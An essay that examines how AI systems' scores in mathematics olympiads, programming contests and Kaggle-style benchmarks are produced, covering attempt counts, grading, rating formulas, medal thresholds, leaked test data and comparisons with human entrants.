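Most of his examples resemble something a developer has done. AlphaProof had extra days and rewritten questions, Gemini had hints, and Nvidia's system wrote hundreds of proofs before handing one in. Quiet withdrawal is the hardest to detect. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that no formal agreements or rules governed AI companies' participation in 2025, and notes that the contest publishes students' marks even when they score zero. A company with a poor result could say nothing. Nvidia did publish a 30 after others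 had announced 42s, so not every company withholds a lower score, but nobody outside the companies knows how many lower scores are missing.

The olympiad's organizers could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used in 2025 or whether people had been involved, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. A disclaimer at the end of Google's announcement similarly states that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct, but that its review did not cover the system or the process that produced them. Dolinar's praise for the solutions as clear and precise is consistent with this, because it is about the written proofs.

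OpenAI had outside medalists grade its proofs instead of IMO coordinators. This is probably the smallest problem with its result, because the proofs are public and their correctness doesn't depend on who grades them. How the model came to write them is still an open question, and IMO certification wouldn't have answered it. The controversy also worried the organizers of the programming olympiad. Their committee's minutes, IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025), record a member describing the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a cautionary tale, with lack of transparency among the main concerns.

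### How far the replies go

If OpenAI's account of its conditions is accurate, the model had no extra time or reworded questions and could not look anything up, which addresses much of Tao's list. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the experimental models could submit only one solution per problem, so the companies could not try several answers on the graders. A system could still write many proofs in private and choose one, and Google says that Gemini explored and combined several possible solutions in parallel.

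An AI system may generate several proofs and submit one, much as a student tries several approaches on scrap paper and hands in one. Whether it is fair to compare their scores depends on who chooses the AI's proof. If a person picks the best one, the score partly measures that person's judgement, but if the system picks, choosing well is part of the ability being tested.

Almost all the benefit of extra attempts depends on recognising a good proof. Suppose a model writes a correct proof one time in a hundred. In 384 independent attempts, it has a 98% chance of writing at least one correct proof, but if it then picks one of its attempts at random to submit, that proof has only a 1% chance of being correct.

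In its first round, Nvidia's system could write 384 proofs of each problem, using three versions of one language model and eight different prompts. Two of these versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. If no proof passed, the system revised up to 16 of its best proofs in response to the judges' criticisms and tried again. A final panel ranked the candidates and chose the submission.

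This worked for four problems within 76 minutes. On the other two, the system's judges gave substantial credit to proofs that earned one mark each from the official graders. The system estimated its total at about 32, but the official score was 30. Moshkov and colleagues later had a panel of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grade the proofs, and the panel's total was also roughly 32. This is a reason for caution about unofficial scores that rest on AI grading alone, since an error of two marks is larger than the margin by which Google DeepMind missed gold in 2024 or Nvidia reached it in 2026.

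Additional attempts also helped less than the calculation above suggests, because they were not independent. Attempts by one version seem to fail on the same problems. On 30 practice problems, doubling one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised its total from 135 to 139 marks out of 210, as graded by the three outside models. Using about the same amount of computing for 64 attempts by a second version raised it to 159.

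The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models on the 2026 problems, running each in its own company's agent software and in a separate program called AutoFyn. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, averaged 20.7 marks in its company's software and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The official threshold for gold was 29, so its average reached gold only in AutoFyn. A different AI model audited each proof, and three past medalists reviewed the audits.

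*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad, or less than 17 marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, using software that had it compare 32 proofs in pairs and pick the best. A separate team then reached gold level with publicly available models, without further training, by building a program that made them check and revise their own proofs.

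The claims about 2025 hold up if "AI system" means the model, software and computers together. They are weaker as claims about a model that anyone could use at the time. Students and machines had the same limit of 4.5 hours per session, but very little else about their conditions was equal. At least in Nvidia's case, the computing power was considerable. Its competition run took about 4,800 processor-hours, equivalent to about 530 advanced graphics processors running throughout both sessions.

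Nvidia's system would have scored slightly higher with more time. Its developers let it continue after the deadline, and at 8 hours 25 minutes it found a better solution to the sixth problem. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 marks, which would have raised the total to 33. The system's solution to the third problem did not improve.

### The gap in the 2025 problems

Even under identical conditions, the 2025 contest could not have shown much about the best systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Chen rated the 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, in order. Since 2000, only one other olympiad has had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

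A solver that could do every problem up to a difficulty rating of 25, and nothing harder, would have scored 35 in 2025. A much stronger solver that could do everything up to 45 would have got the same score. Google's and OpenAI's models might have been anywhere in that range. The sixth problem could have shown a difference between them only if one had been exceptionally strong, since just 6 of the 630 students got full marks on it and 55 others got partial marks.

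The easier five problems added little to what people already knew. Two months earlier, Google had reported that Deep Think solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI points out that the 2025 models had no chance to match AlphaProof's result, because no problem in the contest was rated between 25 and 50. A higher medal in 2025 was therefore poor evidence that the new language models were better than AlphaProof at hard problems.

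Difficulty for people is also only a rough guide to difficulty for machines. The first problem of 2025, about lines drawn through a triangular grid of points, had the lowest difficulty rating. No public model solved it in MathArena's test, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one rated 25. People can see that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. AlphaProof solved the problem rated 40 but failed on one rated 35. Two solvers with the same total score can have quite different strengths, and medals obscure these differences even more for machines than for students.

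Epoch AI credits the 2025 models with one real advance, in reliability. They could submit only one answer per problem, and they produced five proofs without a logical gap. Lean had checked AlphaProof's work, but no computer program checked theirs, so they had to meet a standard of rigor that people recognise but can't easily automate. This seems to be a fair way to interpret the gold scores, and more useful than citing the medal.

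### What 42 adds to gold

A medal shows that a total score on six problems met a cutoff that depended on that year's students. In 2026, "gold" described both Nvidia's result, with four problems solved, and Huawei's, with all six. In 2025, gold required the equivalent of five solved problems.

A perfect score of 42 is more informative than a lower one because it would have earned gold in any year. It also requires solving the hardest problems, which separated the systems in 2026. The weaker models failed to solve the third problem in all 18 of their runs in the AutoFyn experiment, and Nvidia's system earned one mark on it after generating 641 million tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). The difference between scores of 30 and 42 that year reflected mathematical ability, or at least what each system as a whole could do. Of the 666 students, 659 scored below 42, which gives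 a perfect score a percentile rank of 99.

The conditions also matter less once a system solves every problem. AutoFyn added 11.3 marks to GLM 5.2's score but none to that of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that solved every problem with either kind of software. It is hard to attribute such a model's medal to one particular setup.

A perfect score of 42 is only a lower bound on a system's ability. The system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* solved all six olympiad problems and all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which are drawn from an undergraduate competition. On Lean-Eval, a harder set of 304 formal problems, it solved 251, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved 112.

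## Ratings and medals in competitive programming

In a programming contest, entrants write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles, and a computer runs each program on hidden tests with time and memory limits. Entrants can usually fix a failed program and resubmit it, whereas a student at the mathematics olympiad hands in one proof. The number of attempts allowed therefore matters even more in programming contests than in mathematics.

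Many of the AI results come from Codeforces, a website that holds regular contests and gives every participant a rating.

### Estimating a rating

Codeforces uses a version of Elo, the rating system from chess. If two entrants have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that the first finishes above the second is

$$P_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

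To rate a model, developers usually replay old contests. They run the model on the problems, score its programs by the contest's rules, and see what place that score would have earned among the people who entered. Then they look for the rating at which the formula predicts that place. With $n$ people in the contest, the number expected to finish ahead of a model rated $r$ is

$$A(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+10^{(r-r_i)/400}}$$

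This number falls steadily as $r$ rises, so a few guesses are enough to find the right rating. Suppose four people entered, with ratings of 1,200, 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400, and the model's score would have put it third, behind two of them. A rating of 1,500 is too low because it predicts 2.7 people ahead, and 2,100 is too high because it predicts 1.3. The midpoint, 1,800, predicts exactly two, so it is the model's estimated rating. If the model had solved one more problem and come second, the estimate would have been about 2,215, and if it had come first, no finite rating would have fit.

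Real contests have far more entrants, and a careful estimate combines several contests. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025) rated OpenAI's models on 12 contests from late 2023 and 2024, all open to Division 1, the tier for the strongest participants. They chose the rating that made each model's places in the 12 contests most likely, which gave o3 a rating of 2,724.

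The evaluators allowed o3 ten submissions per problem. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a model can work on every problem at once, so they ignored o3's real speed and gave it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. They said that using the real speed would have raised the rating. They also left out one contest because it contained an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, and this was inconvenient to grade. Leaving it out may have raised o3's rating slightly. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that o4-mini-high, a related OpenAI model, had an overall rating of 2,116 but only about 1,500 on interactive problems.

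Other choices can move a rating by hundreds of points. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, tested five models on eight contests and changed one thing at a time:

- **Order of submissions.** Failed attempts before a success cost points. Submitting the failures first instead of last changed one model's rating by up to 394 points.
- **Division.** DeepSeek v3.1 got 2,070 from Division 2 contests and 948 from those in Division 4, the easiest tier.
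- **Luck.** One model's average over the same eight contests differed by 349 points between runs.

The first figure compares the best possible order with the worst, so a typical difference would be smaller. The tests were also partly machine-written, which makes the absolute ratings less reliable than the differences. But the problem also appears in published results. DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its R1 model and later gave 1,530 for the same version.

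### From a rating to a percentile

To turn a rating into a percentile rank, developers look it up in a list of people's ratings. OpenAI used Codeforces' leaderboard of active participants. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark built on Codeforces problems, has a table for all human participants as of November 2024. The two lists give these percentiles for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Rating | OpenAI's percentile | Percentile in CodeElo's table |
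|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th | 93rd |

The lists nearly agree in the middle but differ by 20 points for the weakest model. Inactive accounts probably explain part of the gap. People who enter one or two contests and leave tend to have low ratings, so counting them raises a weak model's percentile. They can't be the whole explanation, since removing them should also have lowered o1-preview's percentile.

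Participants near the top can differ greatly in skill but have similar percentiles. OpenAI put o3 at the 99.8th percentile, among the top 200 active participants, but the best people still solved more problems. Even the full list contains only people who chose to take up competitive programming, so none of these figures is a percentile among programmers in general.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022, is an early example of how much the reference group matters. DeepMind replayed all ten contests from December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) recounts that AlphaCode's average place was in the top 54.3%, slightly worse than the typical entrant. DeepMind also converted the results to a rating of 1,238 and reported that this was in the top 28% of people who had entered a contest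 in the previous six months. The same programs therefore put AlphaCode at about the 46th percentile of one group and the 72nd of another.

In 2023, DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 12 recent contests with more than 8,000 participants each and claimed that it reached the 85th percentile. The contests were either Division 2 or open to both of the top divisions. None were reserved for Division 1, so this result isn't directly comparable with o3's. According to El-Kishky and colleagues, both AlphaCode systems wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten of them.

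### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart of the IMO. School students get six problems, each worth 100 points, across two five-hour sessions. Each problem is divided into subtasks with their own points, and contestants keep their best result on each subtask from up to 50 submissions. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

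In 2024 OpenAI entered a model called o1-ioi, which had the same ten hours and the same 50 submissions per problem as the students. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. To choose which to submit, it wrote test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile of contestants.

El-Kishky and colleagues then calculated what o1-ioi would have scored under a looser limit, and later ran o3 on the same problems:

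| Model | Submissions per problem | How the programs were picked | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | By the ranking method | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | Those that used the most computing | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360, so o1-ioi was an average contestant under the real rules, where it scored 213, and just above the gold threshold under the loose ones, where it scored 362. The model was the same in both cases. With 10,000 submissions, the judge runs every program and keeps the best results, so the score of 362 shows that the model's submissions included good solutions. The score of 213 also depends on how well the model could identify them. Its ranking method recovered only 57 of the 206 points between a random choice and a perfect one.

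A student could not use a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem, because six problems would allow 60,000 submissions in ten hours, or more than one every second. The score of 362 is therefore a reasonable measure of what the model can produce with a perfect checker, which some programming work does have, but it isn't a medal result.

o3's score is much better evidence, because it beat the threshold with 50 submissions. It did so in a retrospective contest, though, and with a newer version of o3 than the one OpenAI had rated on Codeforces. The olympiad took place after that version's training data ended, and the team searched for leaked problems and found none.

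Even under a small submission limit, a model can write many programs before choosing which to submit. o3 wrote about a thousand programs for each olympiad problem and 1,162 for each Codeforces problem. On one Codeforces problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct program about 5% of the time, but o3's first submission passed.

Submissions also help by giving feedback. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) had Nvidia's models attempt the 2025 olympiad in five rounds of ten submissions per problem. After each round, the model saw its subtask scores and wrote new programs. The larger model averaged 304 points with a single program per problem, 344 after the first round and 502 after the fifth. It passed the gold threshold of 438 in the third round, so it would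 have missed gold with only 20 submissions per problem.

The gold threshold was about 360 in 2024, 438 in 2025 and 361 in 2026, so a score of 400 would have earned gold in two of the three years.

### Which problems the models could solve

A rating also averages over problems of very different kinds. For LiveCodeBench Pro, medalists from programming olympiads labelled 584 contest problems by topic and by the kind of thinking they require. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues collected the problems as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online. They also sorted them by difficulty, where a problem's rating is the rating of a contestant who has a 50% chance of solving it. These were the best results in mid-2025, with one attempt per problem and no external tools:

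| Model | Easy (up to 2,000) | Medium (2,000 to 3,000) | Hard (above 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% |

The models did well on problems that can be solved with a standard technique or a long, systematic derivation. o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level, one of Codeforces' top ranks, on combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees, a type of data structure. Most models rated below 1,500 on game theory, greedy algorithms and other problems that depend on spotting one neat idea. People's results varied less from topic to topic. A model's overall rating therefore depends more than a person's on the mix of topics in the chosen contests.

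The zeros on hard problems are weak evidence of how models compare with people of the same rating. By the Elo formula, a person rated 2,116, like o4-mini-high, would solve a problem rated 3,000 less than 1% of the time. But the zeros are evidence against claims that models had overtaken the best human programmers by then.

Results depend on how many programs a model can generate and submit. OpenAI's problem-by-problem results for o3 include 22 problems rated above 3,000. A single random program per problem would have solved about 1% of them on average, but with ten submissions per problem, chosen from 1,162 programs, o3 solved three.

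Newer models score much higher overall. Ficek and colleagues ran several open models on LiveCodeBench Pro, again with one attempt per problem. GLM 5.2 solved 83.8%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 78.2%, and Nvidia's larger contest model 74.5%. The results weren't broken down by difficulty, and the totals don't show how the models did on hard problems. The original 584 problems had an average rating of 1,827. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, only about 8% of the problems would be hard, so a model could score above 80% without solving any of them. Results from live contests are better evidence that models can now solve problems this hard.

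### Three olympiad tasks, three different standings

Alarifi and Alam's study, from October 2026, shows how far a comparison can swing from one task to the next. They gave GPT-5.5 three IOI tasks, phrased in nine different ways, and ran each version nine times. That made 81 runs per task, which they compared with the official results:

| Task | Year | GPT-5.5's average | Average contestant | Average gold medalist |
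|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge | 2022 | 67 | 38 | 77 |
| Message | 2024 | 31 | 37 to 38 | More than twice GPT-5.5's |
| Migrations | 2025 | 25 | 37 to 38 | More than twice GPT-5.5's |

The contestants' average barely changed, while GPT-5.5 went from well above it to well below. The model also scored lower on the more recent tasks. Contamination is one possible reason, since all three tasks came out before the model's training data ended, and solutions to the oldest had been online the longest. But Alarifi and Alam note that three tasks are too few to separate the effect of contamination from other differences between the tasks.

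They also warn that the conditions were unequal and that the figures are "descriptive context rather than a head-to-head" result. GPT-5.5 worked at medium reasoning effort and submitted one program per run, with no feedback. Students had five hours for three tasks, up to 50 submissions for each, and credit for their best result on every subtask. These differences probably explain much of the gap on the newer tasks. Nvidia's larger model gained almost 200 points on the 2025 olympiad when it went from one program per problem to 50 submissions with feedback.

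The wording of the prompt also affected scores. On Prisoner Challenge, the average score ranged from 58 to 79 across prompts. The best prompt, which described the task as a competition against other solvers, averaged slightly above the gold medalists. Someone who reported only that prompt's score could have claimed gold-medalist performance on the task. On Migrations, even the best prompt averaged 34, below the ordinary contestant.

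### Live contests

A live programming contest, like each year's mathematics olympiad, has new problems and a fixed time limit. Its rules also cover submissions, so hardware is usually the main condition they leave unspecified.

| Contest | System | Score | Best human score | Time limit | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC finals, 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 | 5 hours | One each for 11 problems, nine for the last |
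| ICPC finals, 2025 | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 | 5 hours | 17 in total |
| IOI, 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 | Two 5-hour sessions | Up to 50 per problem |

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer. A program earns credit only if it passes every test. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, with ties broken by time. Each wrong submission adds 20 minutes to a team's time if the team eventually solves that problem. OpenAI would therefore still have ranked first despite its eight wrong submissions on the last problem, because no university team solved all 12.

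Four of the 139 teams at the 2025 ICPC World Finals won gold medals. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that Google's system would have placed second. The system also solved a problem that no team solved. It competed remotely under the organizers' guidance and started ten minutes after the teams. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran code to test them, and built on one another's attempts.

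OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad explained in a post quoted by Willison that the company used a group of general models, one of which chose what to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access. They received the problems as the standard PDF, and an official judge scored their submissions alongside the teams', according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

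The two companies' conditions may have differed. In the comments on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings, one user quotes a statement that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", without explaining which restrictions this refers to. As at the mathematics olympiad, ICPC confirmed Google's solutions but not the system behind them.

Both results are strong evidence that these systems could solve finals problems within five hours, but weaker evidence that they match a three-person team, because three people sharing one keyboard can't test several programs at once. Lin and Cheng don't say how much computing power Google used.

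Nvidia reported that its system for the 2026 IOI ran on up to 760 advanced graphics processors. The system had no internet access and, like the students, could make one submission per minute. It wrote 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last. So that it could write that many, Ficek and colleagues compressed the model, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59% to 53% but made it 3.7 times as fast. This was probably the right decision under a 50-submission limit with feedback.

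Nvidia's system beat the gold threshold by 174 points and the top contestant by 37. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) identifies that contestant as Xu Qiwen, who finished first among nearly 400 students. Ficek and colleagues describe the run as unofficial and unsupervised, so the account of its conditions comes from Nvidia itself. They also say the comparison used the same time and submission limits, but not equal resources.

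OpenAI had a wider margin at another 2026 contest, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. In an exhibition match against the finalists of the algorithm division, its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that two of the five problems had no human solvers. The system had no internet access but used extra software to scale up its computing during the contest. OpenAI sponsored the event. The finalists were among the best competitive programmers in the world, so they are a much stronger reference group than the students at the IOI.

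A live contest yields only one result, and luck affects it. After the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues ran a simpler version of their method five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. Every run scored at least 130 points above the gold threshold, but the lowest was three points below Xu's score.

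## Medals worked out after the contest: Kaggle and AtCoder

Some contests rank people by score on problems where a better answer is nearly always possible, unlike olympiad problems, which have correct solutions that a strong enough entrant can find. In one contest on AtCoder, the Japanese programming site, entrants wrote a program that picked 50 of 1,000 food orders and planned a route to deliver them. Shorter routes earned more points, and there was no maximum score.

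Many AI results on such problems come from retrospective contests, in which researchers use the old leaderboard to work out what rank or medal the system would have earned. ALE-Bench covers AtCoder's optimization contests, and MLE-bench covers machine learning contests on the website Kaggle. Researchers need a rule for combining results from dozens of contests, and the choice of rule can greatly change a system's standing.

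### How a few good results raise a rating

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 past AtCoder contests, which typically drew about 1,000 people each. An AI system can test its programs on sample inputs any number of times, but it submits only one for final scoring. The benchmark converts the score into a rank among the original entrants, and the rank into a "performance", a number on an Elo-like scale that usually runs from 0 to 3,500. The human average is 1,260.

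Average performance is the plain mean over all the contests. AtCoder's own leaderboards use a rating that rewards high results and barely penalizes low ones. AtCoder wants people to enter even when they don't expect to do well, and to try risky strategies, so this rule makes sense for them. It suits a model less well, because a model attempts every problem in the benchmark anyway.

Suppose a rating were the average of someone's three best results. An entrant who gets 1,600 in all ten contests would be rated 1,600, while one who gets 2,200 three times and 1,000 seven times would be rated 2,200, despite a lower average of 1,360. AtCoder's formula is more complicated but also favors erratic entrants over steady ones.

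This happened with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When each wrote a single solution per problem, o4-mini-high averaged 841 and Gemini averaged 832. But Gemini's rating was 1,373, in the top 49% of people, while o4-mini-high's was 1,194, in the top 64%. Gemini had reached 1,600 on two of the 40 problems and o4-mini-high on none.

Imajuku and colleagues then gave the models four hours per problem to improve their programs. This time o4-mini-high did best, with a rating of 2,104, in the top 11.8% of people. Its average performance was 1,520, in the top 22.3%.

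The spread of its results shows why the two figures differ. It reached 2,400 on 5% of problems, compared with 4% for people with similar ratings, but it reached 1,600 on only 32.5%, compared with 56.2% for those people. Its 32.5% was close to the 33.9% for people rated between 1,600 and 1,700. Imajuku and colleagues conclude that ratings tend to overstate what AI systems can do, and they recommend using average performance instead. That seems right for any system that enters every contest.

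### Ten problems instead of forty

ALE-Bench also has a "lite" version for cheaper comparisons between AI systems. An AtCoder contest administrator picked its ten problems to be fairly difficult and varied. Imajuku and colleagues rescored o4-mini-high's four-hour runs on these ten:

| Problems counted | Average performance | Standing by average | Rating | Standing by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
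| All 40 | 1,520 | Top 22.3% | 2,104 | Top 11.8% |
| Lite version, 10 | 1,411 | Top 31.2% | 1,386 | Top 48.2% |

The same model, given four hours per problem, therefore ranks either in the top eighth of people or only just in the top half. The rating overstates its standing on the full set and understates it on the small one.

Harder problems explain only part of this, since the average fell by 109 points while the rating fell by 718. Most of the model's best results, including all six that reached 2,000, were on the 30 problems outside the lite set, so the lite rating got no boost from outstanding results. AtCoder's ratings also start low and take several contests to reflect a person's skill, which probably lowered the ten-problem rating too. Ratings from 40 contests and from ten aren't really comparable, even though they use the same formula.

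### Four hours or two weeks

Of the 40 contests, 23 were short, usually lasting four hours, and 17 ran for one to two weeks. With refinement, o4-mini-high averaged 1,677 on the short contests and 1,307 on the long ones, whereas people's averages for the two kinds are almost identical. Judging by the standings that Imajuku and colleagues give for nearby averages, 1,307 would be around the top 42% and 1,677 well inside the top 22%. A benchmark of only short contests would therefore have placed the model much higher relative to people.

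One explanation is that o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs for a problem in four hours, while a person might explore only a few approaches in that time. Over two weeks, people have time to find the more sophisticated methods that long contests reward. But the models had only four hours on the long contests too, so part of the gap may come from their having less time. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

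The pattern was stronger for ALE-Agent, which Imajuku and colleagues built for these contests around Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote roughly 1,000 programs per problem, at a cost of about $100. On the lite set, it averaged 2,285 in short contests and 1,474 in long ones.

### What an MLE-bench medal measures

Kaggle's entrants train models to make predictions from data, such as a dog's breed from a photo. Kaggle scores the predictions on hidden test data and awards medals to the top teams. To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished competitions and removed those run by community members, because Kaggle vets them less strictly. Machine learning engineers then picked 75 of the remaining 586 by hand.

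Chan and colleagues wanted competitions relevant to current machine learning work, with clear instructions and a score they could compute themselves. They excluded any for which they couldn't create a reasonable new test set. These mostly practical filters favour well-defined tasks. They acknowledge that real AI research often lacks a clear problem statement, and that working out the data and the measure of success is part of the job.

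Chan and colleagues needed new test sets because Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret. In most cases, they set aside 10% of the public training data as a new test set, and an AI agent trains a model on the rest. They then compare the model's score on the new test set with the scores that people earned on the original one.

This works if the two test sets are equally difficult. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-level submissions scored similarly on both. But small differences in difficulty matter when many teams have almost the same score. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* project page lists three competitions where the top score is barely above the median. In those competitions, a slightly easier test set could turn an ordinary result into a medal.

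The medal thresholds follow Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |

A bronze medal can therefore mean beating 60% or 90% of the teams. MLE-bench also applies these thresholds to competitions in which Kaggle gave no medals.

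People and agents each had some advantages. People often had weeks or months, and they could submit up to five times a day and see each score. Agents had 24 hours and one graphics processor, and could check only whether a submission was in the right format. But they could use methods invented after the competition ended. They may also have seen winning solutions in training, although GPT-4o did just as well when Chan and colleagues disguised the competitions.

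The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. In October 2024 the best system, OpenAI's o1-preview with software designed for Kaggle, scored 16.9%. When it had eight attempts at each competition and only the best counted, it scored 34.1%. Neither figure is a percentile, and there is no human baseline for the same task, because nobody has asked a group of people to enter all 75 competitions with a day for each. Chan and colleagues note that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. This gives some idea of how hard a perfect score would be, but those nine people chose which competitions to enter and took years over them.

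*The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its agent earned medals in 43.56% of the competitions, and suggests that the agent can exceed "the majority of human machine learning researchers" on specific complex tasks. This claims more than the medal results support. A medal means beating most of the teams in that competition, but Kaggle is open to anyone, and its entrants aren't a sample of machine learning researchers.

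### The leaderboard and its leaks

The newest entries on OpenAI's leaderboard date from February 2026. An agent called Disarray, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is first with 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test answers. The best entries without such an acknowledgment, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both scored 61.3%, more than three times the original record. These entries are ten months old, and newer models would probably do better.

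OpenAI lists faults in 11 of the 75 competitions, and in four of them the data given to the agents reveals the answers. In one of these, where agents predict whether a request for a free pizza will succeed, a field names the person who gave the pizza. The four competitions are worth 5.3 percentage points. If these are the only leaks, Disarray would still have at least 72% without them, so leaked answers alone don't explain its lead. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing results.

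OpenAI also recommends a cheaper Lite set of the 22 competitions that an experienced engineer could handle in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. Scores are much higher on this set, with MLEvolve's rising from 61% to 80%. The set also contains five of the 11 faulty competitions, a disproportionate number for its size.

*EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71% on seven of these 22 competitions. The selection looks reasonable, since the developers sorted the competitions by how well earlier agents had done and included three hard ones. But they ran the agent only once on each, so the rate is six medals out of seven. The Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97%, too wide to place the agent above or below MLEvolve. The seven competitions also make up only 9% of the full benchmark.

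### Was Agent K a Kaggle Grandmaster?

Grandmaster is Kaggle's highest rank, and in competitions it requires at least five gold medals. In November 2024, Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*, reported that Huawei's Agent K had earned the equivalent of six golds, three silvers and seven bronzes. Agent K submitted its predictions to Kaggle itself, which avoids the problem of new test sets. These were its six golds:

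| Competition | Teams | Places that count as gold |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis on movie reviews | 860 | 11 |
| Playground series, season 3, episode 9 | 765 | 11 |
| Playground series, season 3, episode 15 | 693 | 11 |
| Embryo classification | 111 | 10 |
| Sign language image classification | 41 | About 4 |
| SBU AI final project | 37 | 3 or 4 |

None of the six contests seems to have awarded real medals. Kaggle awards medals in its "featured" and "research" competitions. Two of the six belong to its practice series, and a later version of the paper lists the movie review contest among those without medals. The other three appear to be small community contests, a type that Chan and colleagues had excluded from MLE-bench because they were less strictly vetted.

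Grosnit and colleagues defended the claim in a footnote. They wrote Grandmaster "level" because the medals came from community and practice contests as well as featured ones, and they awarded medals to people in those contests by the same rules. Using the same rules makes their head-to-head comparison fair. Agent K won gold more often than its human opponent in 14% of the pairings and less often in 6%. But using the same rules doesn't justify the Grandmaster title, because human Grandmasters had to earn their five golds in competitions that awarded medals.

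A count of gold medals also has the same weakness as AtCoder's rating, because failures don't lower either one. The results covered 65 competitions, all of which Agent K had managed to set up and enter, and it finished in the bottom fifth in 11 of them. Agent K's rating, calculated by a method similar to Elo, put it in the top 38% of 5,856 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions. That rating fell within the middle half of the Grandmasters' ratings in the group. But the comparison used the shared contests, many of them informal, where Grandmasters may not have tried very hard.

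A month earlier, Chan and colleagues had found that o1-preview averaged seven golds in 75 competitions, almost exactly Agent K's rate of six in 65. They noted that five golds are enough for a Grandmaster, but also gave reasons for caution. Some of the competitions awarded no medals, the data and grading had changed, and the agents had newer technology. By Agent K's standard, o1-preview was already a Grandmaster, although it won no medal in 83% of its attempts.

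In the later, more careful version of the Agent K paper, Grosnit and colleagues removed "Grandmaster" from the title, extended the test to 81 competitions and separated competitions that awarded medals from those that didn't. In the first group, an improved Agent K would have won four golds and four silvers, one gold short of the requirement for Grandmaster. In the second, it earned the equivalent of another 21 medals. Its rating was now in the top 18% of 7,311 people, slightly above the median for Masters, the rank below Grandmaster.

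When they excluded submissions that relied on models released after a competition's deadline, Agent K kept 19 of its 29 medals, so about a third of the medals depended on tools that the original entrants couldn't have used. Few papers that compare a system with old leaderboards include this check.

### AI entries in live contests

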